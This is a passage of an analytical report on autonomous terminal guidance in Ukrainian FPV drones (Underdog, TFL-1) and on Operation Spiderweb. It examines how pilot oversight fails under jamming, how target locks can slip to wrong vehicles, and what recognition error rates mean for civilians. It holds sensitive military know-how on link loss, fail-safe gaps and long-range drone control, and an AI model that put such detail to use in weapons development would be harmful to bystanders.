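Tkach reports that NORDA had sold 10,000 software licences by September 2024, at $10 to $50 each, and had orders for another 3,000 a month. By the end of 2025 it had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules to front-line units, according to The New York Times. That is about 1 percent of Ukraine's annual drone output, which Molloy estimates at 4.5 million, and some of the modules may never have been flown. Chivers found that drones under full human control remained far more common and caused most battlefield wounds.

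### Why the override may not be there

Janusz could break off each dive because he had a working radio link. The New York Times explains that designers intended pilots to hand control to software when they expected to lose their link.

The time the pilot has to cancel an attack after locking onto a target depends on where the jamming starts. Suppose he locks onto a parked truck from 2,000 metres away, and a portable jammer blocks the signal within 300 metres of the truck. The software steers the drone for 100 seconds. The pilot can watch and cancel for the first 85 seconds, and the drone flies alone for the last 15. If a jammer on the front line instead cuts the link just after the lock, he has no time to cancel and the drone flies alone for 100 seconds.

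Even in the better case, jamming takes away the picture in the final seconds, when the drone is closest to the truck and the pilot would see it most clearly. He might otherwise have seen a red cross on its side or a child next to it.

The pilot can also lose control of the drone before he loses its images, because commands and images travel over separate links. In the video that Euromaidan Press describes, the drone was reporting signal loss while still sending images that a Russian receiver could pick up. The receiver may have been closer to the drone than the pilot was, so he may not have received the images himself. A pilot who still had images but no control would be unable to stop the drone if he saw it turn towards the wrong car.

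X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has developed a more ambitious system than Underdog. Its founder says the company's quadcopters can attack Russian soldiers with or without a person's approval. He told Chivers that a pilot can abort an attack on a target the software has selected, but that human control can become impossible once communications fail, and the drones could then hunt alone. Chivers could not establish whether this was already happening.

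Some announcements make the override sound more reliable than it can be. In August 2026 NORDA and the American company Palladyne AI said they would combine Underdog with software that divides targets among a group of drones. SmallSat News' *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics Partner to Integrate Autonomous Swarming and Terminal Guidance Software* (2026) reports that the combination would preserve "human-on-the-loop oversight" for authorising attacks, a phrase that usually means a person supervises the system and can step in. Yet in the same article Palladyne's chief executive, Ben Wolff, promotes a swarm that finds targets and passes each one on for attack without constant communications.

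Both statements can be true if a person authorises the attack while the link still works. Once a drone has lost its link, the only oversight is that earlier decision, much like the pilot's mark. The companies had not publicly demonstrated the combined system or named the drones that would carry it, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy*.

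### When the software loses the target

This section has so far assumed that the lock holds. FLIR's *Mission‑Autonomous Pixel Lock for FPV Drones* states that a drone with an ordinary pixel-lock system commits to the attack "until impact or track loss". FLIR, an American maker of thermal cameras and targeting software, is advertising a more elaborate product, so it has an incentive to make cheaper competitors look crude. Its description is still plausible, but it doesn't explain what the drone does after losing track of the target.

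When the drone loses sight of its target, the simplest response is to hold course. A car at 50 kilometres an hour passes behind a 50-metre row of trees in less than four seconds, while the drone flies about 70 metres. If the car comes out where the software expects it, the lock may recover. But if the driver stops behind the trees, or if the drone had only 70 metres left to fly, it will arrive where the software expected the car to be. Smoke can also hide a parked vehicle from the drone.

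If smoke hides the target, software that can recognise objects may search for it again. But the "memory bank" that Mex described to Pavlov and Hunder in November 2025 stores types of object, not the particular car the pilot just marked. If two cars are visible when the smoke clears, the software needs another way to tell which one the pilot meant.

FLIR says its software can pick up a target again after something has hidden it completely, by comparing the object's texture, shape and heat with what the camera saw before. But a version that learns a new object when the operator points to it is still in development. FLIR's page gives no evidence that anyone has used the product in Ukraine.

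A lookalike vehicle is a bigger problem than a tree because the software may not detect that it has lost the target. If the lock slips from the marked truck to a passing one of the same model, the tracking may look as good as before, and a rule to abort when the target is lost would not trigger. A pilot with video might notice the switch, but a pilot without it would find out only if another drone was filming.

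Climbing away would be better for anyone on the ground, provided that the drone can reconnect with its pilot. NORDA has built something close to this. Its co-founder Dmytro Vovchuk told Tkach that in one mode, a jammed drone automatically rises to a set height, flies over the jamming and restores the connection. The pilot could then look again and decide whether to continue.

However, Vovchuk was describing what the drone does when it loses its link, not when it loses its target. A drone that climbed away whenever jamming began could never finish a locked attack under jamming, so the lock presumably takes priority once the pilot has selected it. Vovchuk doesn't say what happens if the drone then loses both the link and the target. Making a failed lock trigger the climb seems an obvious step, but nothing in the interview shows that NORDA has taken it.

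The drone may also miss. A Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in *Ukraine's Pursuit of Drone Autonomy*, that terminal guidance sometimes worked adequately, but that a gust near the ground could carry a drone off course. He said the software couldn't then make the drone try again. A human pilot who still has a link can pull up after a miss and make a second pass. A drone that can't do this hits the ground or whatever is behind the target.

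NORDA's own results suggest that such failures are rare. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports the company's figure of 93 percent "mission effectiveness" for version 0.8 of the software, based on an analysis of more than 1,000 combat mission reports. The article does not define "effectiveness" or specify whether the analysis includes flights in which the pilot never locked onto a target. A NORDA executive had earlier told Reuters that the company could not always confirm hits visually. Even if the figure is right, about 70 missions in every 1,000 went wrong, and the danger to bystanders depends heavily on where those drones came down.

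### A timer or an empty battery

A lock timeout would limit how long the drone chases a target or searches for one it has lost. The New York Times account of Underdog mentions neither a timer nor a rule that makes the drone destroy itself if the attack fails. Tkach, InternetUA and Ukraine's Arms Monitor don't mention either one, although all three spoke to NORDA's executives. A timer would be sensible, but that doesn't show that Underdog has one. NORDA may have one that it prefers not to advertise, since a Russian driver who knew the setting could try to stay hidden until it ran out.

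A timer could start when the pilot locks onto the target, but its limit would then need to depend on the distance to the target at that moment. An attack from 2,000 metres takes at least 100 seconds, so an engineer might allow 120. With the same limit, a drone that locked from 400 metres could keep flying for 100 seconds after it should have hit, covering another 2 kilometres.

The other option is to start the clock when the software loses the target. Five seconds would be enough for the car to pass the row of trees, and would limit the blind flight to 100 metres. This limit is much tighter, but it wouldn't help with the lookalike truck or the chase into the village, because the software never registers a loss in either case and the clock never starts. A cautious designer would probably want both clocks.

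Without either, the battery still ends the flight eventually. The captain who brings new technology into Ukraine's Khartia Brigade told The New York Times that many drones with these functions have short battery lives. But a battery is a poor substitute for a timer.

Chivers reports that the flight from launch to the final approach often takes more than 20 minutes at common distances. If a drone that can fly for 25 minutes locks on after 20, it can fly another 6 kilometres in the 5 minutes it has left. In the long chase, it would run out of power just before it caught the truck. If it locks on after 10 minutes, it can fly another 18 kilometres in the remaining 15 minutes, and would catch the truck with more than nine minutes to spare. The drone can fly alone for three times as long in the second attack, for a reason unrelated to the danger to people near the target. Someone who sets a timer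 can at least consider how long the pilot's decision is likely to remain a good one.

What the drone does when its time runs out also matters. It could climb and try to reach its pilot, as NORDA's jammed drones do. It could land, but that would leave live explosives where a farmer or a child could find them. Self-destruction avoids that and keeps the electronics out of enemy hands, which is a real concern for armies. Russian analysts, for example, took apart a damaged Bumblebee, the American-backed drone that hit a warehouse at Borysivka despite losing its link on the way. But a drone that blows itself up over a street may do as much harm as one that misses its target.

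"Abort" can also mean breaking off an attack without ending the mission. FLIR says that its software keeps checking the angle of attack, its confidence in the track and other conditions, and can wave off when these are no longer good enough. The company stresses that the drone may then reposition itself, wait and attack again. This could well prevent a bad strike on the first pass, but it could also keep an armed drone in the air for longer without a link, acting on an increasingly old decision by the pilot. For someone near the target, an abort function without a time limit may be worse than a miss into an empty field.

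Customers may not be asking for limits either. Kyiv Post reports that when the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones announced its own guidance module, it said the module takes control when communication fails and guides the drone to strike "Alone. Without you." and with no escape for the enemy. This will appeal to an army that has lost thousands of drones to jamming, but that army has less reason to pay for a feature that ends some attacks early, unless stray drones endanger its own soldiers.

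Developers are also automating more of the flight before the final dive. Militarnyi's *Dwarf Engineering Presents Narsil Drone Homing Module* describes drones with another Ukrainian module that flew themselves to a chosen point, using only the camera image, before homing began. At the speed used here, each kilometre of such flight adds 50 seconds of autonomous flight, though the pilot may still have a link for some of it.

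The next version of NORDA's Underdog will highlight possible targets on the pilot's screen while the link lasts, but the pilot will still have to approve the strike. NORDA's chief executive, Nazar Bigun, told Oboronka that combining this recognition software with terminal guidance and navigation without satellites should allow fully autonomous strike missions in early 2027, InternetUA reports. A drone on such a mission could be out of contact with its pilot from soon after take-off, and its recognition software would have to select the target, which the pilot now does with a cursor.

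## Target recognition and target classes in the TFL-1 module

TFL-1 is a guidance module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes for FPV drones. As with Underdog, a pilot picks the target, but TFL-1 also has a neural network that helps it track the target, and one of its modes is for armoured vehicles. If that mode prevents the drone from attacking anything else, the restriction would still apply after the drone loses its link to the pilot. But the mode may only help the drone track armoured vehicles better.

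### How the software takes over

The module consists of a camera and a small computer board, which fit where an FPV drone's front camera normally sits. CSIS puts its price at $50 to $100. A drone from the manufacturer Vyriy with the module installed cost about $448 in September 2025, according to DroneXL (2026), so the module made up roughly 11 to 22 percent of the price. Pilots have flown with TFL-1 since March 2025, and DroneXL cites a report that Ukrainian factories now produce tens of thousands of drones a month with modules from TFL-1's maker.

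The company demonstrated the module to CSIS. The pilot watched ordinary analogue video, which is grainy but cheap, with an enlarged view of the area ahead. Once a moving truck was in the enlarged view, the pilot flipped a single switch. A red square enclosed the truck and the software took control. One algorithm tracked the truck and another flew the drone, while a neural network continuously identified the truck's edges.

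According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, one of the biggest improvements in the company's software is that it can recognise a target through shadows and treelines, where a pixel lock can slip off the target.

When The Fourth Law launched TFL-1 in July 2025, it said the computer took over for the last 500 metres, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which summarises reporting by Le Monde, puts the distance at 400 to 500 metres, or 20 to 25 seconds of flight at the speed assumed for Underdog. The range has since grown, and on the Kolibri 10 Advance, which The Fourth Law and TAF Industries put on sale in 2026, the operator can mark a target from up to 1,000 metres away.

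According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, if jamming starts before the pilot has marked a target, a cruise mode keeps the drone on course until control returns. The article doesn't describe what happens if control never returns. None of these accounts mentions a search area or a lock timeout for TFL-1.

### Is the armour mode a restriction?

Velhan lists three modes for the module: green for manual tracking, red for AI targeting, and blue for an enhanced neural-network mode for armoured targets. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* also describes the blue mode as "tuned for armored targets".

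Neither account says that the blue mode rejects anything. "Tuned for" normally means adjusted to work especially well on one kind of object, which doesn't rule out working on others.

The other evidence also points to a tracking aid. In the CSIS demonstration, the neural network worked on a truck that the pilot had already marked. Velhan quotes an engineer called Tony, who said that reliable AI guidance was "extremely difficult" to achieve, especially when it had to recognise soldiers on foot without advanced optics. A tank is much bigger than a soldier, with a more distinctive outline, so a developer working with cheap cameras would naturally start with tanks. The mode may be for armour simply because the software recognises armour best.

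An easy test would be to switch an unarmed drone to blue, put the mark on a civilian van and see whether the software accepts the lock. Neither the company nor the brigades that use the module appear to have published such a test.

Even if blue mode did prevent a lock on the van, the pilot could presumably switch to red, since Velhan says that drones with the module attack personnel as well as equipment. A strict armour mode would be more useful after link loss. Suppose a pilot locks onto a tank in blue mode, the link fails, and the tank drives behind a house just as a bus comes out. If the software can lock only onto armour, the lock should not move to the bus, although it might move to a different tank. If the mode only improves tracking, the lock could move to the bus.

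### What the software knows, accepts and may attack

"Target class" can mean the objects developers trained the software to recognise, those someone has set it to accept, or those a commander permits the unit to attack.

Training determines which labels the software can give to a shape. The Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, keep a large collection of labelled military footage, and CSIS reports that vetted companies can train their software on selected parts of it. The team also keeps a separate set of test pictures. For a particular Russian tank, these include pictures of it in different colours, under camouflage, in a bush and with an anti-drone net. According to CSIS, the test set also helps to measure false alarms, but developers need many pictures of tractors to measure how often the software mistakes one for a tank, because pictures of tanks mostly show how often it misses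 a tank.

Such pictures also help in training. A network trained only on tanks has to classify a tractor as either a tank or background, but if it is also trained on tractors, it can label it as a tractor.

The setting lists the labels the drone will act on and specifies how confident the software must be. Software might recognise eight kinds of object but accept only two as targets. After the drone loses its link, this list is the only kind of class limit that still works, because the drone can check it in flight. Neither The Fourth Law nor the reporting on TFL-1 describes such a list.

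A commander's permission is harder to put into software than a target class. An order might allow attacks on trucks on a supply road tonight, but only while soldiers are using them and not near a clinic. A network can recognise a truck, and a drone with a position fix might stay away from the clinic, but the camera may be unable to show who is in the truck.

Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that software on Ukrainian drones could distinguish a tank from a human, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. She said this was partly because most of the footage Ukraine had collected came from cheap analogue cameras. Better cameras might show a uniform more clearly, but a civilian can wear an old army jacket.

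By this measure, armour is a fairly good target class because civilians rarely use tanks. However, both armies use Soviet-designed tanks, so even software that never mistook another vehicle for a tank could direct a drone to attack a friendly one.

### An invented example of a leaking limit

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe TFL-1 or any other product. Suppose a drone that may attack only military trucks searches by itself an area with 2 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles. The software detects 90 percent of military trucks, and it mistakes 5 percent of civilian vehicles for military trucks.

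If the software correctly marks 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly marks 5 percent of civilian vehicles, then among 2 military trucks and 20 civilian vehicles it would mark, on average, 1.8 trucks (2 × 0.9) and 1.0 civilian vehicle (20 × 0.05). About 36 percent of its marks would be wrong, because there are ten times as many civilian vehicles as military trucks. The manufacturer could still truthfully advertise software that is right about 90 percent of military trucks and 95 percent of civilian vehicles.

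The share of wrong marks depends heavily on the traffic, even though the software is the same in every row of this table.

| Military trucks | Civilian vehicles | Correct marks | Wrong marks | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 5 percent |
| 2 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 36 percent |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 74 percent |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.0 | 100 percent |

A class limit therefore works much better on an empty track near the front than on a busy road behind it. A buyer would learn very little about how it performs on the busy road from a test on a military range, where almost everything in view is a target.

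The bottom row is the worst case for a drone without a link. If both military trucks leave before it arrives, any target it marks is wrong. If each of the 20 civilian vehicles independently has a 5 percent chance of being mistaken for a target, there is a 64 percent chance that the software mistakes at least one.

In practice, errors would probably not be independent between passes. The software might misidentify a farmer's old army truck with a canvas cover as a target every time, so a second pass would not prevent the strike.

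Engineers can make the software stricter by raising the confidence it requires before marking a target. If it then detected only 70 percent of military trucks but mistook only 1 percent of civilian vehicles for them, it would average 1.4 correct marks and 0.2 wrong ones per area. One mark in eight would be wrong instead of more than one in three, but the drone would miss an average of 0.6 military trucks per area instead of 0.2. The stricter setting would make civilians on the road safer but the drone less useful to the army, which is the customer.

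The 90 percent detection rate may be too high. The Fourth Law also makes a module that finds Shahed-type drones, the long-range attack drones Russia sends against Ukrainian cities, in thermal camera images. Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives the module's claimed recognition accuracy as around 80 percent. The article does not define accuracy, so the two figures may not be comparable, but a warm engine against the sky should be easier to pick out than one truck among many.

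### When a person must confirm each mark

If the drone needs a pilot's approval before it attacks, the software still makes one wrong mark on average, but the pilot can reject it. If the pilot approves every correct mark and rejects 90 percent of the wrong ones, 0.1 wrong attacks remain for every 1.8 correct ones, and the share of wrong attacks drops from 36 to 5 percent.

A tired or hurried pilot will do worse. If the pilot rejects only half of the wrong marks, 22 percent of attacks are still aimed at the wrong target, and approving every mark returns the share to 36 percent. The pilot will also miss the military trucks that the software missed, unless he or she searches the rest of the picture.

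The pilot's main advantage over the software is information from sources other than the drone's camera. A reconnaissance crew may have watched soldiers load the truck, or the pilot may know that a bus uses this road every morning. A pilot who has only the drone's grainy picture may well make the same mistakes as the software.

An operator can approve a target or override the drone only while the link works. A rule that a human must confirm every target therefore does little under jamming unless the software is set to hold fire when it receives no confirmation.

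TFL-1 largely avoids the problem because the pilot finds and marks the target first, and the software doesn't search the road for others. DroneXL stresses that nobody has claimed the Kolibri searches for targets on its own. Recognition errors can still matter if the lock slips, but the software doesn't treat all 20 civilian vehicles as possible targets from the start.

### What the success rates count

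Most published figures for onboard guidance are hit rates, which measure something different from recognition accuracy.

| Result | Who reported it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 times better | The Fourth Law, cited by Ukraine's Arms Monitor | Mission success, with no starting rate |
| From 20 to 80 percent | The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent | Drones that hit their targets, in preliminary results from one brigade |
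| Around 80 percent | Ukraine's Arms Monitor, without a source | Hits in combat |
| 10 out of 10 | Test data cited by Velhan | The first trial launches |
| About half of 20 | A brigade's drone pilot, cited by Velhan | The brigade's first combat strikes |
| From 10–20 to 70–80 percent | CSIS, in a study based on interviews | Strikes by drones with autonomous navigation, not only TFL-1 |

Azhnyuk has also given a lower figure, a gain of two to three times, according to dev.ua's *The founder of miltech startup TheFourthLaw said the company's autonomy module increases*. The effect of such a gain depends on the starting success rate. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPVs succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent at most. A fourfold gain, the top of the company's range, would raise the ordinary rate to between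 40 and 60 percent. It cannot apply to the highly skilled pilots, because quadrupling even a 30 percent rate would give 120 percent.

The CSIS estimate comes from outside the company, but the study gives no count of the flights behind it. CSIS summarises the change as a three- to fourfold improvement, although its ranges imply a factor of between 3.5 and 8. It also reports that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine. This is mostly the same claim in another form, because a drone with a 12 percent chance of success needs about eight attempts per hit on average, and one with a 75 percent chance needs 1.3.

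CSIS also mentions that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" instead of at an exact point. That is accurate enough for a trench, but the danger to anyone near the target depends heavily on the size of the radius.

The two sets of results from users are small but more informative. In the trials, all ten drones hit their targets, including some in places that radio signals couldn't reach, and the customer ordered 30 more modules. Ten trials are too few to show that the hit rate is close to 100 percent, since a system with a true hit rate of 74 percent would hit ten targets in a row about one time in twenty.

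The combat result comes from the 412th Nemesis Brigade, which bought 100 modules. A pilot with the call sign Jazz said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded. If the true success rate had been 80 percent, 10 or fewer successes would occur in only about one in 400 batches of 20 strikes. The brigade may have faced harder conditions or still been learning to use the module, and the software has probably improved since. But 80 percent looks too high for a new user to have expected at that stage.

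A success rate of half is still several times the ordinary rate that operators gave CSIS, and it is at the top of the range for highly skilled pilots flying by hand. On this thin evidence, the early module may have helped average pilots match very good ones, but given very good pilots little advantage.

An army doesn't need to settle these questions before buying the module. DroneXL calculates that if the company's claims are right, each successful strike becomes 40 to 70 percent cheaper. Even if the claims are badly exaggerated, a module that adds 20 percent to a drone's cost pays for itself once the hit rate rises by more than a fifth, for example from 15 percent to just over 18 percent. The Nemesis result is well above that threshold if the brigade's crews started anywhere near the ordinary hit rate.

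None of these figures measures how often the drones hit the wrong target. Failures include both a drone that lands in an empty field and one that turns towards a passing ambulance. A hit means only that the drone reached the object the pilot marked, so if the pilot mistook a civilian van for a Russian military one, the unit might well record the strike as a success.

### The company's plans for target selection

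The Fourth Law plans to move beyond guidance. Tech.eu's *The Fourth Law secures funding for autonomous defencetech robotics* (2025) lists five stages. The first two are guidance for ramming a target and for dropping bombs on one, and the third is target detection and engagement, which Ukraine's Arms Monitor calls "Autonomous Search and Destroy". CSIS reports that the company was already testing software to find and track targets, and that it hoped pilots would eventually need only to launch the drone and choose a point on a map.

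At that stage the pilot would choose a place instead of an object. The software would have to search for a target among the vehicles there, as in the invented example, and its errors would put everyone on the road at risk.

The company told Ukraine's Arms Monitor in written answers that AI would not replace operators in the next two to three years, but that autonomous systems might carry out certain standard missions by themselves within five to ten years. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that full autonomy was already feasible in one-off demonstrations, but he distinguished these from mass deployment.

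Maksym Savanevskyi, the company's communications director, explained why jamming may become less effective and discussed decoys in an October 2026 interview with LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site. An army that can no longer jam drones has more reason to deceive their cameras. CSIS notes that both armies already use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, which can fool human operators as well as software.

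The company has not argued against regulation elsewhere, although the headline sounds like such an argument. When Ukraine's Arms Monitor asked whether international agreements could hold back Ukrainian AI, the company strongly disagreed. It said such agreements raise standards for testing and oversight, and called this "a competitive advantage, not a constraint".

That may be sincere, but the article's example is an undemanding ministerial statement from a 2024 summit in Seoul, with security, innovation and inclusiveness as its goals. A rule requiring developers to measure and publish how often their software marks civilian vehicles as military would be much more demanding for a company that wants to sell search-and-destroy drones.

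## Chosen airfields and aircraft types in Operation Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025, planners chose the airfields, and probably the individual aircraft, before any drone took off. With Underdog and TFL-1, by contrast, a pilot picks the target during the flight. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), which ran the operation, said afterwards that some drones used artificial intelligence to carry on after losing their signal. Most independent analysts think pilots flew the drones into the aircraft by hand, at least in the strikes shown on video.

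### From the trucks to the airfields

Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 small quadcopters into Russia and hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked near air bases, some at fuel stations. The SBU then opened the cabin roofs remotely, and 117 drones took off for four bases: Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo nearer Moscow. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defence intelligence company Janes, lists a fifth target, Ukrainka in the Far East, but the munitions meant for it exploded on the way.

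Belaya is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, far beyond the reach of an FPV drone's radio, so the pilots received video and sent commands over Russia's 4G mobile networks. Federico Borsari of the think tank CEPA notes that this hid the control signals among civilian phone traffic, where Russian forces would struggle to find or disrupt them. The pilots sat in Kyiv, according to UNN's *The most audacious operation of modern warfare*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, said the drones had several types of communication but did not name the others.

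Commands sent over such a link arrive late. Assuming a delay of half a second, a drone flying at 10 metres a second travels 5 metres before it responds, and one flying at 40 metres a second travels 20 metres. The drones therefore carried ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that keeps an aircraft level and on its heading until the next command arrives.

ArduPilot can also fly a drone from one programmed point to the next. Its planning software appears in the footage the SBU released, and Janes concludes that the drones flew programmed routes to the bases, where operators probably took manual control. The computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver reached the same view. His *Walking Into Spiderwebs* (2025) explains that a drone can wait for further commands at the end of such a route.

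In UNN's *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation*, Maliuk describes the pilots entering the control point at five in the morning and giving up their phones. Each then received a specific aircraft to attack, a model of the terrain and a route to fly. Weaver writes that operators steered at "available targets", which implies they had more choice on arrival. Both accounts could be right, because a pilot whose assigned bomber was already burning would have wanted another target.

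### What happened after a lost signal

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) wrote in its 4 June statement, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, that some drones "switched to a pre-planned route using AI after losing signal". It added that the warhead activated automatically when a drone approached and touched a specific target.

The SBU's statement is vague. Neither a charge that explodes on contact nor a programmed route requires AI, and hobbyists' autopilots have followed programmed routes for years. The SBU did not say how many drones lost their signal, which aircraft, if any, those drones hit, or whether the pilots regained control before impact. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes the signal losses as temporary. If they were, the autopilot may only have flown the drones until the pilots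 regained control.

If the signal did not return, the drone could hover at the last programmed point until its battery ran out, or fly on to the position of a parked aircraft and crash into it. The SBU's wording suggests that at least some drones did the latter.

In this kind of programmed continuation, unlike target lock, the drone flies to a position on a map. It does not need to detect the bomber, but it will hit whatever is at that position. With satellite navigation, the error might be a few metres, which is small enough to hit a Tu-95 bomber with a 50-metre wingspan. If jamming forced the drone to estimate its position from speed and heading, an error of 2 percent over 7 kilometres would put it 140 metres off, and it would need a camera and recognition software to find the aircraft.

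The SBU may not have had such software ready. In a report published three months after the attack, the Security Service of Ukraine (2025) repeated its account of the lost signals and wrote separately that it was working on AI that would let drones track and hit a target after losing contact with their pilot. The SBU could have been improving something it already used, but the passage reads more like a description of an unfinished project.

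### Museum bombers and marked weak points

Planners studied where to hit each type of aircraft. The SBU released pictures with particular points marked, and its footage shows drones striking those points. Maliuk said the fuel tanks were the priority.

CSIS suggests that the SBU also trained recognition software on old Soviet bombers in Ukrainian museums. The software would learn to recognize whole aircraft and parts such as fuel tanks and missile mounts. It could then highlight a fuel tank for the pilot or, in a more ambitious version, steer the drone into it. Museum aircraft are good training material because the operational bombers have the same shape and are no longer produced.

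The marked pictures do not show that the drones flew with any of this software, because a human pilot would also need to know where the fuel tanks are and would learn it from the same pictures. The precise hits do not show this either, because a skilled pilot flying slowly towards a parked aircraft could achieve them by hand.

The accounts agree fairly well about the flight to the base and differ mainly about the last approach.

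| Account | Flight to the base | Last approach to the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | Some drones followed a programmed route after losing signal | Warhead activated on contact; steering not explained |
| UNN, after the Wall Street Journal | Pilots guided the drones over mobile networks | Pilots guided them to the aircraft |
| Janes | Programmed route | Pilots probably took manual control |
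| Weaver | Programmed route | Pilots apparently took manual control |
| CEPA | Programmed route, with pilots connected | Pilots steered; software may have helped, but no direct evidence |
| CSIS | Remote control through an autopilot | Software probably helped; no public confirmation of autonomous strikes |

An SBU source also told Kyiv Post that the drones were "remotely operated in real time", in a passage that does not mention AI. This account and the 4 June statement could both be true if most drones kept their link and a few lost it.

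Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* argues that one drone's movement on its final approach makes onboard AI decisions "highly likely". But the pilots' commands passed through an autopilot that smoothed the drone's flight, so its movement would have looked somewhat automated even under human control. Grey Dynamics also compares the drones to DJI's Mavic series, while CEPA identifies them as the Osa, a Ukrainian FPV model.

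Weaver's case for manual control is stronger. The drones in the longer videos flew at about 10 metres a second, although their frames can reach 40, and one landed on a bomber's wing, as one would expect if pilots were coping with a delay. An autopilot can fly slowly too, but Weaver adds that a fully autonomous attack would have had no reason to space out the launches. The SBU's own video of a flight at Belaya shows smoke already rising from other aircraft as the drone arrives, so the drones at that base, at least, came one after another, although the SBU has since described the attack as simultaneous.

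That video, described in the Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases new video from special operation ‘Spider Web’*, follows a drone from the truck roof to a Tu-22M3 bomber. Like other combat video, it needed a working link, so it is good evidence of how pilots flew the connected drones but almost no evidence about any that permanently lost their signal. The public record therefore supports manual control for the filmed strikes, but it does not establish that a drone flying without its pilot hit any particular aircraft.

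### How many aircraft the drones hit

The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Janes matched the attack videos to satellite images taken before and after, and counted 12 destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The destroyed aircraft were seven Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. The SBU also listed the Tu-160, Russia's largest bomber, which Janes did not.

Official estimates fall between these counts or close to one of them (Reuters, *Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025; Meduza, 2025; RBC-Ukraine, *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb*).

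| Who made the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, June 2025 | 41 | "Most of them" |
| President Zelensky, in Meduza | 41, the SBU's figure | About half |
| A senior NATO official, in Meduza | About 40 | 10 to 30 |
| SBU, in RBC-Ukraine | 41 | More than 10 |
| US officials, in Reuters | Up to 20 | Around 10 |
| Janes | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |

The best-supported figure is a dozen aircraft destroyed. The number hit could well be higher than 14, because a small charge can damage a bomber without leaving a mark visible to satellites. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) has since expanded its claim, and its later retrospective, *June 1, 2025*, describes all 41 aircraft as "destroyed".

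Even if the drones hit 41 aircraft, 76 of the 117 must have missed, failed or struck an aircraft that another drone also hit. Nobody has published a full account of where these drones came down. The governor of the Ryazan region, where Dyagilevo is, reported that a fragment of a downed drone had damaged the roof of a residential building but injured no one. Irkutsk's governor reported that a drone fell on an old building in a village near Belaya.

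### Why a bomber base is an easy case

No public source documents a software boundary, a lock timeout or an abort rule for the drones that lost their signal. Their limits came mostly from the planning, in which a person had chosen a military airfield, a parked aircraft on it and a launch point close by.

The most important factor was that the aircraft were parked. The Japanese defence ministry's research institute, NIDS, places the launch points within 5 to 10 kilometres of the bases. At 10 metres a second, a drone needs almost 12 minutes to fly 7 kilometres, seven times as long as the longest Underdog attack on a stationary target. Flying that long without a pilot would be reckless if the target were a truck, but a bomber can stand in the same place for days. Janes found two Tu-22M3s in a satellite image from 29 May, and drones landed on both three days later.

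If a bomber had left in the meantime, a drone on a programmed route would have hit an empty parking space. This would have wasted the drone but done little other harm, because military airfields keep most civilians away from the aircraft. Anyone nearby would mainly be soldiers, though some bases also employ civilian mechanics.

The targets would also have been easier to recognise than usual. A Tu-95 is huge, has swept wings and four pairs of propellers, and looks nothing like a ground vehicle. Other aircraft on the SBU's list are less distinctive. The A-50 radar plane is a converted Il-76, a transport that civilian airlines also fly, and software might confuse the two if it missed the large dome on top. This hardly matters at Ivanovo, but at a civilian airport the same mistake could lead a drone to hit a transport parked next to an airliner.

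An aircraft of the right type is not necessarily a useful target. At least one of the two A-50s that drones landed on at Ivanovo had no engines. Maliuk's planners could have learned that from good photographs, but a network trained to find A-50s would have marked the aircraft anyway.

NIDS puts the range of these drones at a little over 10 kilometres, so one launched 7 kilometres from a base had enough battery for only a few extra kilometres if it strayed. Weaver expects that autonomous fixed-wing drones, which use much less energy, could attack from perhaps 50 kilometres away.

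These limits did not protect people at the launch points. After the drones had left, the trucks blew up, some beside public roads, and the driver of the truck bound for Ukrainka died when it caught fire.

### The same drone over a road or a street

If the SBU had sent one of these drones after a fuel truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a highway, the truck would have moved about 10 kilometres in the 12 minutes the drone needs to fly 7. The programmed position would have been useless, and a drone that flew there anyway could have hit another vehicle.

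Without a pilot, the drone would have to find the truck again by its appearance, among others that look the same, before attacking it. In its earlier March 2025 study of Ukrainian autonomy, CSIS listed difficulty tracking fast-moving or camouflaged targets among the reasons Ukraine was introducing the technology gradually. The bombers were neither moving nor well hidden, so success against them would not show that the software could follow a truck.

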